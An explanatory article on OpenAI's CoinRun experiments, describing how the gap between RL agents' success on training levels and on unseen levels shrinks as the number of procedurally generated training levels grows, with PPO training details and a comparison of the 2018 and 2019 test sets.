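# The CoinRun experiments: how overfitting in reinforcement learning depends on the number of training levels

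## Overfitting in reinforcement learning and how unseen levels reveal it

OpenAI researchers built CoinRun, a simple platform video game, in 2018 to measure whether an agent that has learned to play some levels can also play others. The player's character starts at the left of a level and must dodge obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A computer program generates each level from a number, so the researchers could make as many levels as they liked. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, and then tested them on levels they had not trained on. Agents trained on a few hundred levels collected the coin almost every time on those levels but failed far more often on new ones. With the image network most commonly used at the time, a small difference remained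 even at 16,000 levels.

### Agents, rewards and policies

The CoinRun experiments use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent acts on an environment, which here is a game. At each timestep the agent receives an observation, which in a video game is usually the image on the screen, and picks an action, such as a jump. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward that scores what just happened. In CoinRun the only reward is a fixed positive amount for collecting the coin. An episode is one run from start to end, which in CoinRun is one attempt at one level.

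The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: given an observation, it assigns a probability to each action available. Training aims at a policy that collects as much reward as possible over an episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return at time $t$ as the sum of the rewards from that moment on, each one shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

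$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent gets a slightly higher return by reaching the reward sooner. The value function gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. Because CoinRun gives a reward only at the coin, the value of a position is roughly the chance of reaching the coin from it, discounted for the time it takes to get there.

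There are far too many possible screen images for a program to store a separate entry for each, so researchers use a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. In the CoinRun study, one network takes in the image and outputs both the policy, which is a probability for each action, and the estimated value, which is a single number. After a stretch of play, the learning algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the value the network had predicted. If the return was higher than the predicted value, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that action more probable for similar images, and if it was lower, less probable.

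This procedure does not inherently favor features that matter in every level. The edge of a pit calls for a jump in any level, while a particular arrangement of crates may occur in only one. As long as the agent keeps meeting that level, jumping when those crates appear earns just as much reward as jumping at the edge of a pit.

### Overfitting and the generalization gap

Overfitting happens when a system does well on its training material by fitting the peculiarities of that material, and then does worse on new material of the same kind. The term comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and researchers judge it by its score on a test set of examples held back from training. In reinforcement learning the extreme case is memorisation, where the agent succeeds on a training level because it recognises that particular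 level, and so fails on a new one.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalization gap as the expected return on the training levels minus the expected return on the test levels. A CoinRun episode brings either the fixed reward or nothing, so the average undiscounted return is proportional to the success rate, the percentage of episodes in which the agent collects the coin. The gap can then be stated in percentage points. For agents with a standard three-layer image network and 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues report figures that work out as follows:

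Success rate: 97.85% on the training levels, 70.54% on unseen levels.
Generalization gap: 97.85 − 70.54 = 27.31 percentage points.

Kirk and colleagues describe two weaknesses of measuring overfitting by the gap between training and test scores. An agent that presses buttons at random does equally badly on all levels, so its gap is about zero, and the gap therefore needs to be read alongside the test score. If the test levels are harder or easier than the training levels, the gap reflects that difference as well as overfitting. The second problem matters for CoinRun because the difficulty of its test levels changed between two versions of the paper.

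### Why Atari scores could not show the gap

Kirk and colleagues note that if the training and test environments are identical, the generalization gap is zero whatever the agent has learned. Most reinforcement learning research up to 2018 used identical environments. The field's main benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. Researchers trained an agent on a game and then reported its score on the same levels of that game. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the post that announced CoinRun, likened this to testing on the training set in supervised learning.

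Machado, Bellemare and colleagues pointed out another weakness of the Atari games in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). Each game began in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always led to the same outcome, so an agent could score well by replaying a good sequence without looking at the screen. Several of them had written a program, the Brute, that did little more than search for such sequences. Under an earlier test protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games.

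To catch this, Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the agent's previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25 at each step. The Brute's average score in *Asterix* fell from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, a well-known learning algorithm that does use the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123, so DQN had learned more than a fixed list of button presses. But sticky actions don't change the levels, and an agent can react sensibly to small disturbances in a level it has memorized.

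Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested for overfitting using the alternative modes built into Atari games. They trained DQN for 50 million frames in a game's default mode, then scored it in a variant without further training. In a *Space Invaders* variant whose shields slide from side to side, the agent averaged 259 points, while an agent trained from scratch in that variant for the same number of frames averaged 754. In a variant of *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, with different traffic, the corresponding scores were 15.8 and 29.9. Scores in the default mode did not reveal this weakness. Some of the loss may come from differences in the task itself, because a variant changes how the game behaves as well as how it looks.

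A later experiment came closer to isolating the effect of fixed levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presented Procgen, a suite of 16 games that grew out of CoinRun, and used it to imitate the Atari arrangement. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels, moving on after each success and starting over after a failure. In most of the games they became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores showed steady progress. When the researchers put the levels in random order, test scores collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

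### Counting levels as data

To measure a gap, a researcher needs many levels that the agent has not seen, which procedural generation supplies. Risi and Togelius (2019), in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*, define it as the creation of game content by algorithm and trace it to games much older than deep learning. *Rogue* (1980) built a new dungeon for every play, partly because its makers wanted to be surprised by their own game. *Elite* (1984) fitted thousands of planets into a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory by rebuilding each star system from a number, the seed, every time the player visited, instead of storing the planets.

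A level generator makes many random choices, such as how long a section is or where an obstacle stands. The seed fixes all of them, so the same seed always gives the same level. A researcher can therefore train an agent on exactly 500 levels by picking 500 seeds, then test it on levels from other seeds. CoinRun has 2<sup>32</sup> seeds, about 4.3 billion. An agent on the unbounded training set gets a newly drawn seed for every episode. It sees about two million levels during training, and only a few hundred of them would be repeats.

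The number of training levels can therefore serve the same purpose as the number of training examples in supervised learning. The researcher varies it, holds everything else constant and measures the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. This tests whether an agent can generalize from one environment to others of the same family. Murphy distinguishes this from the more familiar kind of generalization, in which an agent handles new situations within a single environment. A Go program needs only the familiar kind, because the board and the rules never change.

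Seeds let an experimenter control how many levels the agent gets, but not how those levels differ from one another. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue against benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone, and recommend adding factors that the researcher can set directly. Level counts are also hard to compare between games, since 500 levels from a generator with little variety may contain less information than 50 from a more varied one.

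Unlike a labelled photograph in supervised learning, which is the same each time the model sees it, a level yields different data each time the agent plays it. The policy picks actions partly at random and changes during training, so the agent takes different routes, dies in different places and sees different images. OpenAI gives an average episode length of about 100 timesteps, so the main runs of 256 million timesteps contained roughly 2.5 million episodes. With 100 training levels the agent plays each one about 25,000 times, and with 16,000 levels about 160 times. (OpenAI's post gives a range of "thousands to millions" of times, which fits the timesteps spent in each level better than the number of attempts.) Every run therefore has the same amount of experience, and only its variety differs. Reducing the number of examples in supervised learning reduces both, unless the researcher adds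 artificial variations of the remaining examples.

### From Sonic to CoinRun

Some researchers had already begun to test agents on separate levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a single level of a simple *Zelda*-style game. The agents nearly reached the maximum score on that level but often scored lower than a random policy on other levels. Training on four levels helped only slightly.

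CoinRun's immediate forerunner was another OpenAI benchmark, which Nichol, Pfau and colleagues released in April 2018 in *Gotta Learn Fast*. It had 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, with 47 for training and 11 for testing. The test levels mostly reused scenery and objects from the training levels in new layouts. An agent could train on the 47 levels for any length of time. It could then play each test level for 1 million timesteps and keep learning as it played, which is known as fine-tuning. Its score on a level was its average over all 1 million timesteps.

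Reaching the end of a Sonic level earned 9,000 points, with a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the learning algorithm later used in the CoinRun study, averaged 1,489 points when trained from scratch on each test level and 3,128 when first trained on the 47 training levels. Human players, after two hours of practice on the training levels, averaged 7,438 over an hour on each test level. Prior training clearly helped PPO on new levels, but only to a limited extent. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, averaged 2,749 without prior training. Even a scripted method that did not use the screen image and replayed its highest-scoring button sequences averaged 1,904, more than PPO without prior training.

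Nichol and colleagues also saw overfitting after roughly 50 million timesteps, when their agents kept improving on the training levels but not on the test levels. They doubted that their Sonic benchmark was enough to study generalization, partly because mastering a level involves some memorization.

The Sonic benchmark is of limited use for studying how overfitting depends on the number of training levels. It has only 47 hand-made training levels, which leaves little room to vary the number. Fine-tuning also makes the score harder to interpret, because a good result can reflect what the agent learned before the test or during its million timesteps on the test level. Cobbe and colleagues later wrote in the Procgen paper that agents struggled to generalize from so few levels and that progress was hard to measure.

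CoinRun removed these obstacles. Its generator can produce training sets of any size. The agent is tested zero-shot, meaning it plays unseen levels with no further training, so its score reflects only what it learned beforehand. Cobbe and colleagues also designed the game to be much easier than Sonic, so that existing algorithms, given enough levels and time, would learn to play nearly all levels well. Therefore, when an agent trained on 500 levels fails on new ones, the game's difficulty cannot be the main explanation, because the same algorithm can master the game with more training levels.

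Karl Cobbe, Oleg Klimov, Chris Hesse, Taehoon Kim and John Schulman, all at OpenAI, used CoinRun to study how many levels an agent must practise on before it plays new levels as well as familiar ones, and whether a different network or training method could narrow the gap between the two. Klimov, Hesse and Schulman had also worked on the Sonic benchmark. The team posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2018 and published it in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019. In July 2019 they replaced the preprint with a revised version, which reports different test results.

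## The CoinRun game and how the agents were trained

### The game and its level generator

On the way to the coin, a CoinRun character meets stationary obstacles, such as saws, and moving ones, such as enemies that walk back and forth. Touching an obstacle kills the character. An episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. Cobbe and colleagues gave no points for progress and no penalty for dying, so a character that dies and one that runs out of time both score zero. Because the coin always lies at the far right, an agent can earn the full reward by heading right and surviving, without looking for the coin.

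At each timestep the agent chooses one of seven actions: run left, run right, jump straight up, jump left, jump right, press down or do nothing. A perfect player needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to finish a level, depending on its difficulty. CoinRun later became the first game in the Procgen suite, where, as Cobbe and colleagues note, the same actions on the same level always have the same result. In that version, attempts at a level differ only because the policy picks its actions partly at random.

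The level generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty affects later choices, including how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. Extra obstacles lower the success rate quickly. An agent that gets past each obstacle 97% of the time, independently of the others, would finish a level with ten obstacles only 74% of the time.

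Cobbe and colleagues mixed levels of different difficulty to form a curriculum. An untrained agent rarely reaches the coin in a hard level, and without the coin it gets no reward to learn from. It gets its first rewards in easy levels, and what it learns there helps it in harder ones. The researchers kept the mix constant throughout training for simplicity.

A small training set can get an uneven mix of difficulties by chance. Among 100 levels, about 33 should have the highest difficulty, but the number can easily vary from about 24 to 43. In a set of 16,000 levels, the share stays within a percentage point of one third. Two training sets of 100 levels from the same generator can therefore differ noticeably in difficulty.

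### What the agent sees

The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel color image centered on the character, so the agent sees only the nearby part of a level.

A single image does not show motion. If the character is in the air above a pit, the best action depends on whether it is rising or falling, and the image may look the same in both cases. Researchers who train agents on Atari games usually solve this by giving the network the last four frames together. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes this method, called frame stacking, as part of OpenAI's standard code. Another solution is a recurrent network, which carries memory from one timestep to the next.

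Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the upper left corner of each image. The shade of one square gives the character's horizontal velocity and the shade of the other its vertical velocity, so the network can choose an action without any memory of earlier images. The researchers also tried frame stacking and recurrent networks. Agents learned adequately with all three methods, but fastest with the painted squares. The other two methods gave a similar overall pattern of results, with somewhat worse generalization.

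Because the agent has no memory, it has no record of a saw that is briefly hidden by an enemy walking in front of it. The agent also cannot replay a memorized list of button presses, as the Brute did on Atari games, because it cannot count how many buttons it has pressed. To memorize a CoinRun level, the network must recognize places in that level from the image.

### The training runs

Cobbe and colleagues ran the main experiment with two image networks. The baseline, Nature-CNN, came from DeepMind's 2015 work on Atari games and has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other, IMPALA-CNN, is a deeper network from DeepMind's 2018 IMPALA system.

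The researchers trained nine agents for each network. Eight had fixed training sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth had the unbounded training set. At the start of every episode, the program drew a level uniformly at random from the agent's set, regardless of whether the agent had just succeeded or failed. The agent therefore could not learn a fixed order of levels or get stuck on one it found difficult.

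Every agent trained for 256 million timesteps, whatever the size of its training set. The researchers repeated the whole experiment five times and generated new training sets each time, so the differences between repetitions reflect both which levels were generated and the randomness of training. Each network had 45 runs in total, or about 11.5 billion timesteps.

Anyone can rebuild the training sets from the code that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues released. One option sets the number of levels, and a second number selects which ones. With the default settings and 500 levels, the program produces the same levels that the researchers used to compare networks and training methods. In their blog post, Cobbe and colleagues encouraged other researchers to train on this set so that they could compare test results directly. The original comparisons used three runs on identical levels, so the spread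 between runs reflects only the randomness of training and does not show how much the results would change with a different 500 levels.

### How PPO trains the agent

All the agents learned with PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between two phases. The agent first plays with its current policy and records what happens. The algorithm then uses the recording to adjust the network's weights. After that, it discards the recording and collects a new one with the adjusted policy.

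Agents in the CoinRun study collected experience in recordings called rollouts. Eight parallel processes each ran 32 copies of the game, so the same policy played 256 copies at once. Each copy ran for 256 timesteps per rollout. When an episode ended, that copy drew a new level and continued.

Arithmetic, timesteps in one rollout: 8 × 32 × 256 = 65,536.
Arithmetic, rollouts in one run: 256,000,000 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 3,900.

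The usual Atari setup that the ICLR Blog Track describes runs 8 copies of the game for 128 timesteps each, or 1,024 timesteps per rollout. A CoinRun rollout is 64 times larger, so each round of learning uses several hundred episodes, usually from many different levels.

**Scoring the actions.** The algorithm next estimates the advantage of each action, which measures how much better or worse things went after it than the network had predicted. The calculation starts with the prediction error at a single timestep:

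$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $V(s_t)$ is the network's estimate of the value of the current situation, $V(s_{t+1})$ is its estimate one timestep later, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and the network gives the current situation a value of 0.9. If the character now dies, there is no reward and no next situation, so $\delta_t$ is −0.9. CoinRun has no explicit penalty for dying, but the algorithm still treats it as a large loss because the agent misses a coin it was likely to reach.

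The action that caused a death may have come several timesteps earlier, for example a jump that started too late. PPO therefore adds later prediction errors to the advantage of an earlier action, with less weight the later they come:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999 and $\lambda$, which controls how quickly the weights shrink, to 0.95. Each further timestep multiplies the weight by about 0.949. If the jump leads to a death 10 timesteps later, that error of −0.9 has a weight of 0.59 and lowers the jump's advantage by about 0.53. An error 50 timesteps later has a weight of 0.07. A more distant coin affects an early action's advantage mainly through the value estimates, which gradually become accurate further back from the coin.

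The sum has to stop where the rollout stops, often in the middle of a level. For the rest of the level, the algorithm uses the network's value estimate for the next image.

The researchers chose a discount factor of 0.999 because levels can take up to 500 timesteps. A coin worth 1 that is 500 timesteps away still has a value of 0.61 at the start of the level. With the more common factor of 0.99, its value would be 0.007, and the agent would have almost no incentive to play the start of a long level well.

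**Adjusting the policy.** The algorithm now uses the advantages to change the probabilities of the actions. Playing the game takes a lot of computation, so it is efficient to use each rollout more than once. However, Schulman and colleagues found that adjusting the policy repeatedly on the same data often changed it so much that it was ruined.

PPO's solution is to limit how much the algorithm can gain by changing the probability of an action. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent chose it. PPO maximizes the average over the data of

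$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the given range counts as the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, suppose that the agent jumped when the probability of jumping was 50%, and that the jump turned out well. Raising the probability to 60% improves the objective, but raising it further brings no additional gain. If the jump turned out badly, the gain stops at 40%. The limit applies only to changes in the direction that the advantage favors. If an adjustment has made a good action less probable, the objective still counts the full loss and pushes the probability back up.

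Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit.

During CoinRun training, each worker shuffled its 8,192 recorded timesteps and split them into 8 minibatches of 1,024. For each minibatch, it calculated how the weights should change, and the program averaged these changes across the 8 workers before applying them. The workers made 3 passes, or epochs, through the data from each rollout, which gave 24 weight updates per rollout and about 94,000 over a full run.

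The training objective has two further terms. The same network produces the policy and the value estimate, so the algorithm trains both together. It subtracts a term for the squared error of the value estimates and adds an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action and reaches its maximum, about 1.95 for seven actions, when all are equally likely. Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the entropy by 0.01, so the bonus is never more than about 0.02. It discourages the policy from settling on one action before the agent has tried enough alternatives.

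Small differences in PPO code can change results greatly. The ICLR Blog Track lists average scores on the Atari game *Breakout* of 114 for an earlier version of OpenAI's own PPO code and 409 for a later one. The CoinRun code requires one specific version of OpenAI's library, so anyone who repeats the experiment with that code avoids this source of variation. A researcher who writes PPO from the published equations may get different success rates even with the settings above.

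### How often an agent met each level

The agent trained on the unbounded set played about 2 million levels, one per episode, so its episodes averaged about 128 timesteps. If the other agents also played about 2 million episodes, each one's average number of attempts per level is about 2 million divided by the number of levels in its training set.

Arithmetic, 100 training levels: 2,000,000 ÷ 100 = 20,000 attempts per level.
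Arithmetic, 16,000 training levels: 2,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 125 attempts per level.

The same division for all eight fixed sets, along with the average number of attempts at each level in a single rollout of about 512 episodes, gives:

| Training levels | Attempts per level in the whole run | Attempts per level in one rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.51 |
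| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 0.13 |
| 8,000 | 250 | 0.06 |
| 12,000 | 167 | 0.04 |
| 16,000 | 125 | 0.03 |

With 100 levels, nearly every rollout includes several attempts at every level. With 16,000 levels, a given level appears about once every 31 rollouts on average, and the algorithm adjusts the weights roughly 750 times on other levels between attempts at it. Anything the network learns that helps only in that level has to last through all those adjustments.

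These counts are estimates because agents that die early have shorter episodes, so they fit more into a run, and agents with different training sets die at different rates. The counts are somewhat lower than those implied by OpenAI's average episode of 100 timesteps. On either estimate, only the sets of up to 2,000 levels reach a thousand attempts per level, the low end of the range in Cobbe and colleagues' blog post.

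### Measuring success

After training, Cobbe and colleagues measured each agent's success rate over 10,000 episodes on its training levels and, without any further training, over another 10,000 on test levels. In the 2018 version of the paper, the test levels all had the highest difficulty, while in the 2019 version they had the same mix of difficulties as the training levels.

A success rate measured over a limited number of episodes has some random error, in the same way that an opinion poll does. For a true success rate $p$ and $n$ episodes, the standard error is

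$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Arithmetic, standard error at 90% success: √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

The standard error is largest at 50% success, at 0.5 points. The generalization gap is the difference between two such measurements, so if both are near 90%, its standard error is about 0.4 points. The choice of test episodes could therefore explain a gap of half a point but not one of 20 points.

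The variation between training runs is larger than this error. For Nature-CNN agents with 16,000 levels, the success rate on training levels averaged 89.24% over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.77 points. Measurement error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.31 points. Most of the remaining variation must come from the training sets and from chance events during training, so testing each agent on more episodes would do little to improve precision. More training runs would help, but each one takes another 256 million timesteps.

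A test level could also, by chance, be one the agent had trained on. Cobbe and colleagues did not exclude this in their code because they considered the probability negligible. With 16,000 training levels and about 4.3 billion seeds, the chance is about 1 in 270,000 for each test episode. For the agent trained on the unbounded set it is about 1 in 2,100, so around 5 of its 10,000 test episodes would use a level it had already played, most likely just once. Even if the agent solved all 5 only because it had played them before, this would raise its test score by 0.05 percentage points.

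## How the gap shrank as training levels increased

### Results for the baseline network

Agents using Nature-CNN, the three-layer baseline network, overfit less when trained on more levels, but the gap between their success on training levels and on new ones closed slowly. With 100 training levels, they collected the coin in 99.5% of episodes on those levels and 66.8% on new ones. With 16,000, the figures were 89.2% and 87.6%. The table gives averages over five runs for five of the nine training set sizes. These averages come from the 2019 version of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, in which the test levels had the same mix of difficulties as the training levels.

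| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on new levels (%) | Generalization gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | about 90 | about 0.8 |

(Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two columns before them.)

As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the gap in success rate between training levels and new levels shrank by 31 percentage points. About two thirds of that came from better play on new levels, where success rose by 20.8 points, and the rest from worse play on the training levels, where success fell by 10.2 points. After training, an agent with 100 levels fails on them about once in 180 episodes. An agent with 16,000 levels practices each one far less often and fails on them about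 once in nine episodes.

From 100 to 4,000 training levels, training success fell by 9.3 points and success on new levels rose by 11.6, so the gap shrank by 20.9 points. From 4,000 to 16,000 levels, training success fell by only 0.9 points and success on new levels rose by another 9.2, so the gap shrank by 10.1. The gap shrank about twice as much in the first stage, but success on new levels rose by similar amounts in both, even though the number of levels grew fortyfold in the first stage and only fourfold in the second.

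Training success also stopped falling. It was 88.9% at 8,000 levels, 89.1% at 12,000 and 89.2% at 16,000, and these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Agents with the unbounded training set reached 90.9%, even though they were almost always seeing levels for the first time and the 16,000-level agents had practiced theirs more than a hundred times. This 1.6-point difference is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

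In supervised learning, a model's score on its training examples usually falls as the number of examples grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues later found that in many Procgen games, training scores rise again once the training set passes a certain size. They attribute this to the curriculum that the mix of levels provides. If what an agent learns on one level helps on others, a larger set gives it more useful steps between easy and hard levels, and it can end up playing the whole set better. The effect is weak in CoinRun with Nature-CNN, but it means that training performance doesn't have to keep falling as levels are added.

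The agents trained on an unbounded set of levels had the best results Nature-CNN achieved in 256 million timesteps, but they still failed on about one level in ten. A shortage of levels cannot explain these failures. The larger IMPALA-CNN network did better with the same supply of levels, so the failures are partly due to Nature-CNN itself.

### The change of test set

The gaps were much larger in the 2018 version of the paper, which tested only on hard levels. Its training success rates match those in the 2019 version to two decimal places. This suggests that Cobbe and colleagues kept the same trained agents and changed only the test. The table gives the 2018 results for all nine training set sizes, with the standard deviation over the five runs after each ±.

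| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on new high-difficulty levels (%) | 2018 gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 ± 0.09 | 30.46 ± 2.93 | 69.0 |
| 500 | 97.85 ± 0.46 | 36.56 ± 1.40 | 61.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 ± 0.65 | 39.40 ± 0.94 | 56.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 ± 0.71 | 43.32 ± 1.09 | 49.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 ± 1.04 | 50.57 ± 2.19 | 39.6 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 ± 1.08 | 61.17 ± 1.53 | 27.8 |
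| 12,000 | 89.11 ± 0.58 | 67.62 ± 0.41 | 21.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 ± 0.77 | 70.25 ± 1.18 | 19.0 |
| Unbounded | 90.87 ± 0.53 | 77.16 ± 1.54 | 13.7 |

With 100 training levels, the success rate on new levels is 30.5% in the 2018 version and 66.8% in the 2019 version. With 16,000 training levels, it rises to 70.3% and 87.6%. The gap between success rates on training levels and new levels is about twice as large in the 2018 version as in the 2019 version at 100 training levels, and about eleven times as large at 16,000.

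Cobbe and colleagues used hard levels in 2018 to separate good agents from weak ones more clearly, and they used the same kind of test for a maze game in the same paper. Agents trained on the unbounded set of levels had a test score 46.7 points higher than agents trained on 100 levels when the 2018 levels were used, and 23.3 points higher with the 2019 levels. Easy levels are less useful for comparing agents because most agents finish most of them.

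The hard test is less suitable for measuring a gap. In 2018, the success rate of the unbounded agents fell from 90.9% in training to 77.2% on the test, although they had no fixed set of levels to overfit to. That 13.7-point gap comes from the test's difficulty, and it almost disappears on the 2019 test.

The 2018 and 2019 versions tested the same agents, so each 2018 gap equals the 2019 gap plus the extra points lost on hard levels. Weak agents lose more points on hard levels than strong agents do, so subtracting 13.7 points from all the gaps in the 2018 table does not correct them.

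Arithmetic, 100 levels: 69.0 = 32.7 + 36.3.
Arithmetic, 16,000 levels: 19.0 = 1.7 + 17.3.
Arithmetic, unbounded: 13.7 = 0.8 + 12.9.

The choice of test levels accounted for a little over half of the 2018 gap at 100 training levels and more than nine tenths at 16,000. Subtracting 13.7 points from both gaps would leave 55.3 points at 100 levels and 5.3 at 16,000, both far more than the gaps on matched levels.

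A larger loss for weak agents is expected when levels are longer and have more obstacles. In the earlier example, an agent that gets past each obstacle 97% of the time finished 74% of levels with ten obstacles. An agent that gets past each one 99% of the time would finish 90%. With only three obstacles, the difference would be much smaller, with the two agents finishing 91% and 97% of levels.

The two tests together also give a rough estimate of the agents' success rate on the easier levels. If "high difficulty" means the highest of the three settings, about a third of the 2019 test levels had it, so the 2019 score is roughly one third of the success rate on hard levels plus two thirds of the success rate on the others.

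On the easier levels, the calculated success rate rose from about 85% with 100 training levels ((3 × 66.8 − 30.5) ÷ 2) to about 96% with 16,000 ((3 × 87.6 − 70.3) ÷ 2).

The same calculation gives about 92% for 4,000 training levels and between 96% and 97% for the unbounded set. These estimates could be off by a point or two because they combine two separate tests, but the overall trend is much larger than that. An agent trained on only 100 levels could finish most new levels of low and medium difficulty. It mainly lacked the ability to finish hard ones, and it had seen only about 33 of those in training. An agent trained on 16,000 levels had seen more than 5,000 hard levels. It did practically as well as the unbounded agent on easier levels, and nearly all of the remaining difference was on hard ones.

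In their December 2018 announcement, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that they tested the agents on "never-before-seen levels", but they did not mention difficulty. Readers comparing the training and test curves in the post's graph would naturally have attributed the whole gap to overfitting.

The public code still uses the older test. Cobbe and colleagues have archived the repository and expect no further updates. According to its instructions, the test command draws levels from all high-difficulty levels, while the command for measuring training performance draws them from the agent's own training set. Subtracting one result from the other gives the kind of gap reported in 2018. The baseline trained on 500 levels scores 36.6% on the older test and 70.5% on the 2019 test, so comparing a new method's score on the repository's test with the 2019 baseline would make the method look about 34 points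 worse than it is.

When the same group built Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a limited set of levels and tested them on the full distribution, as in the 2019 version. Some later researchers deliberately change the difficulty. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains CoinRun agents on easy levels with a few stationary obstacles, then moves them to harder levels with enemies they have never met. The agents are allowed to learn from a small number of samples in the new levels, so the experiment measures adaptation to a changed game. In the 2018 test, the agents had already trained on levels of every difficulty, and the hard levels contained no new kinds of elements.

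### Gap and shortfall

The generalization gap compares an agent with itself, on familiar levels and on new ones. The unbounded agents make another comparison possible: how much lower does an agent score on new levels than one that had an unlimited supply of training levels? This difference can be called the shortfall. For an agent with $N$ training levels,

$$\text{gap}_N = \text{train}_N - \text{test}_N \qquad \text{shortfall}_N = \text{test}_\infty - \text{test}_N$$

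where "train" and "test" are success rates and $\infty$ stands for the unbounded set. Both start from the same test score, so they differ only in what they compare it with:

$$\text{gap}_N - \text{shortfall}_N = \text{train}_N - \text{test}_\infty$$

The gap is the larger of the two whenever an agent does better on its training levels than the unbounded agent does on new levels.

| Training levels | 2019 gap | 2019 shortfall | 2018 gap | 2018 shortfall |
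|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 69.0 | 46.7 |
| 500 | 27.3 | about 19.5 | 61.3 | 40.6 |
| 4,000 | 11.8 | about 11.7 | 39.6 | 26.6 |
| 16,000 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 19.0 | 6.9 |
| Unbounded | about 0.8 | 0 | 13.7 | 0 |

In the 2019 results, the Nature-CNN agent trained on 100 levels had a gap of 32.7 points between its success on training levels and on new ones. It solved 99.5% of its training levels by memorizing them, but even with an unlimited supply of training levels it solved only about 90% of new ones. More levels could therefore have raised its test score by at most 23.3 points. The other 9.4 points of the gap could close only through a fall in training success, which did fall as the number of levels increased.

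At 4,000 levels, the gap between the agents' training and test success almost equals their shortfall from the unbounded agents' test success, because their training success (90.2%) happens to match the unbounded agents' test success (about 90%). At 16,000 levels, the shortfall is larger than the gap. About 1.6 points of the 2.5-point shortfall arise because the 16,000-level agents do slightly worse on their training levels than the unbounded agents do on theirs. The other 0.9 points or so come from a larger gap between training levels and new ones.

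The shortfall is more useful than the gap when the test levels are harder than the training levels, because both agents in the comparison are tested on the same levels and the added difficulty affects both. The 2018 shortfall is therefore a fair measure of how much a limited training set lowers performance on hard levels, but the 2018 gap doesn't fairly measure overfitting on any kind of level.

A small gap can also occur when agents play poorly. Cobbe and colleagues saw this in some Procgen games, where agents did badly on both training and test levels. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), a program generated new levels for some agents during training. These agents did badly on the test levels and on the fixed set of training levels used as the reference, so their gap was small. They tended to play well on the kind of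 levels the program had generated, which had drifted away from the intended ones, but the gap did not measure this.

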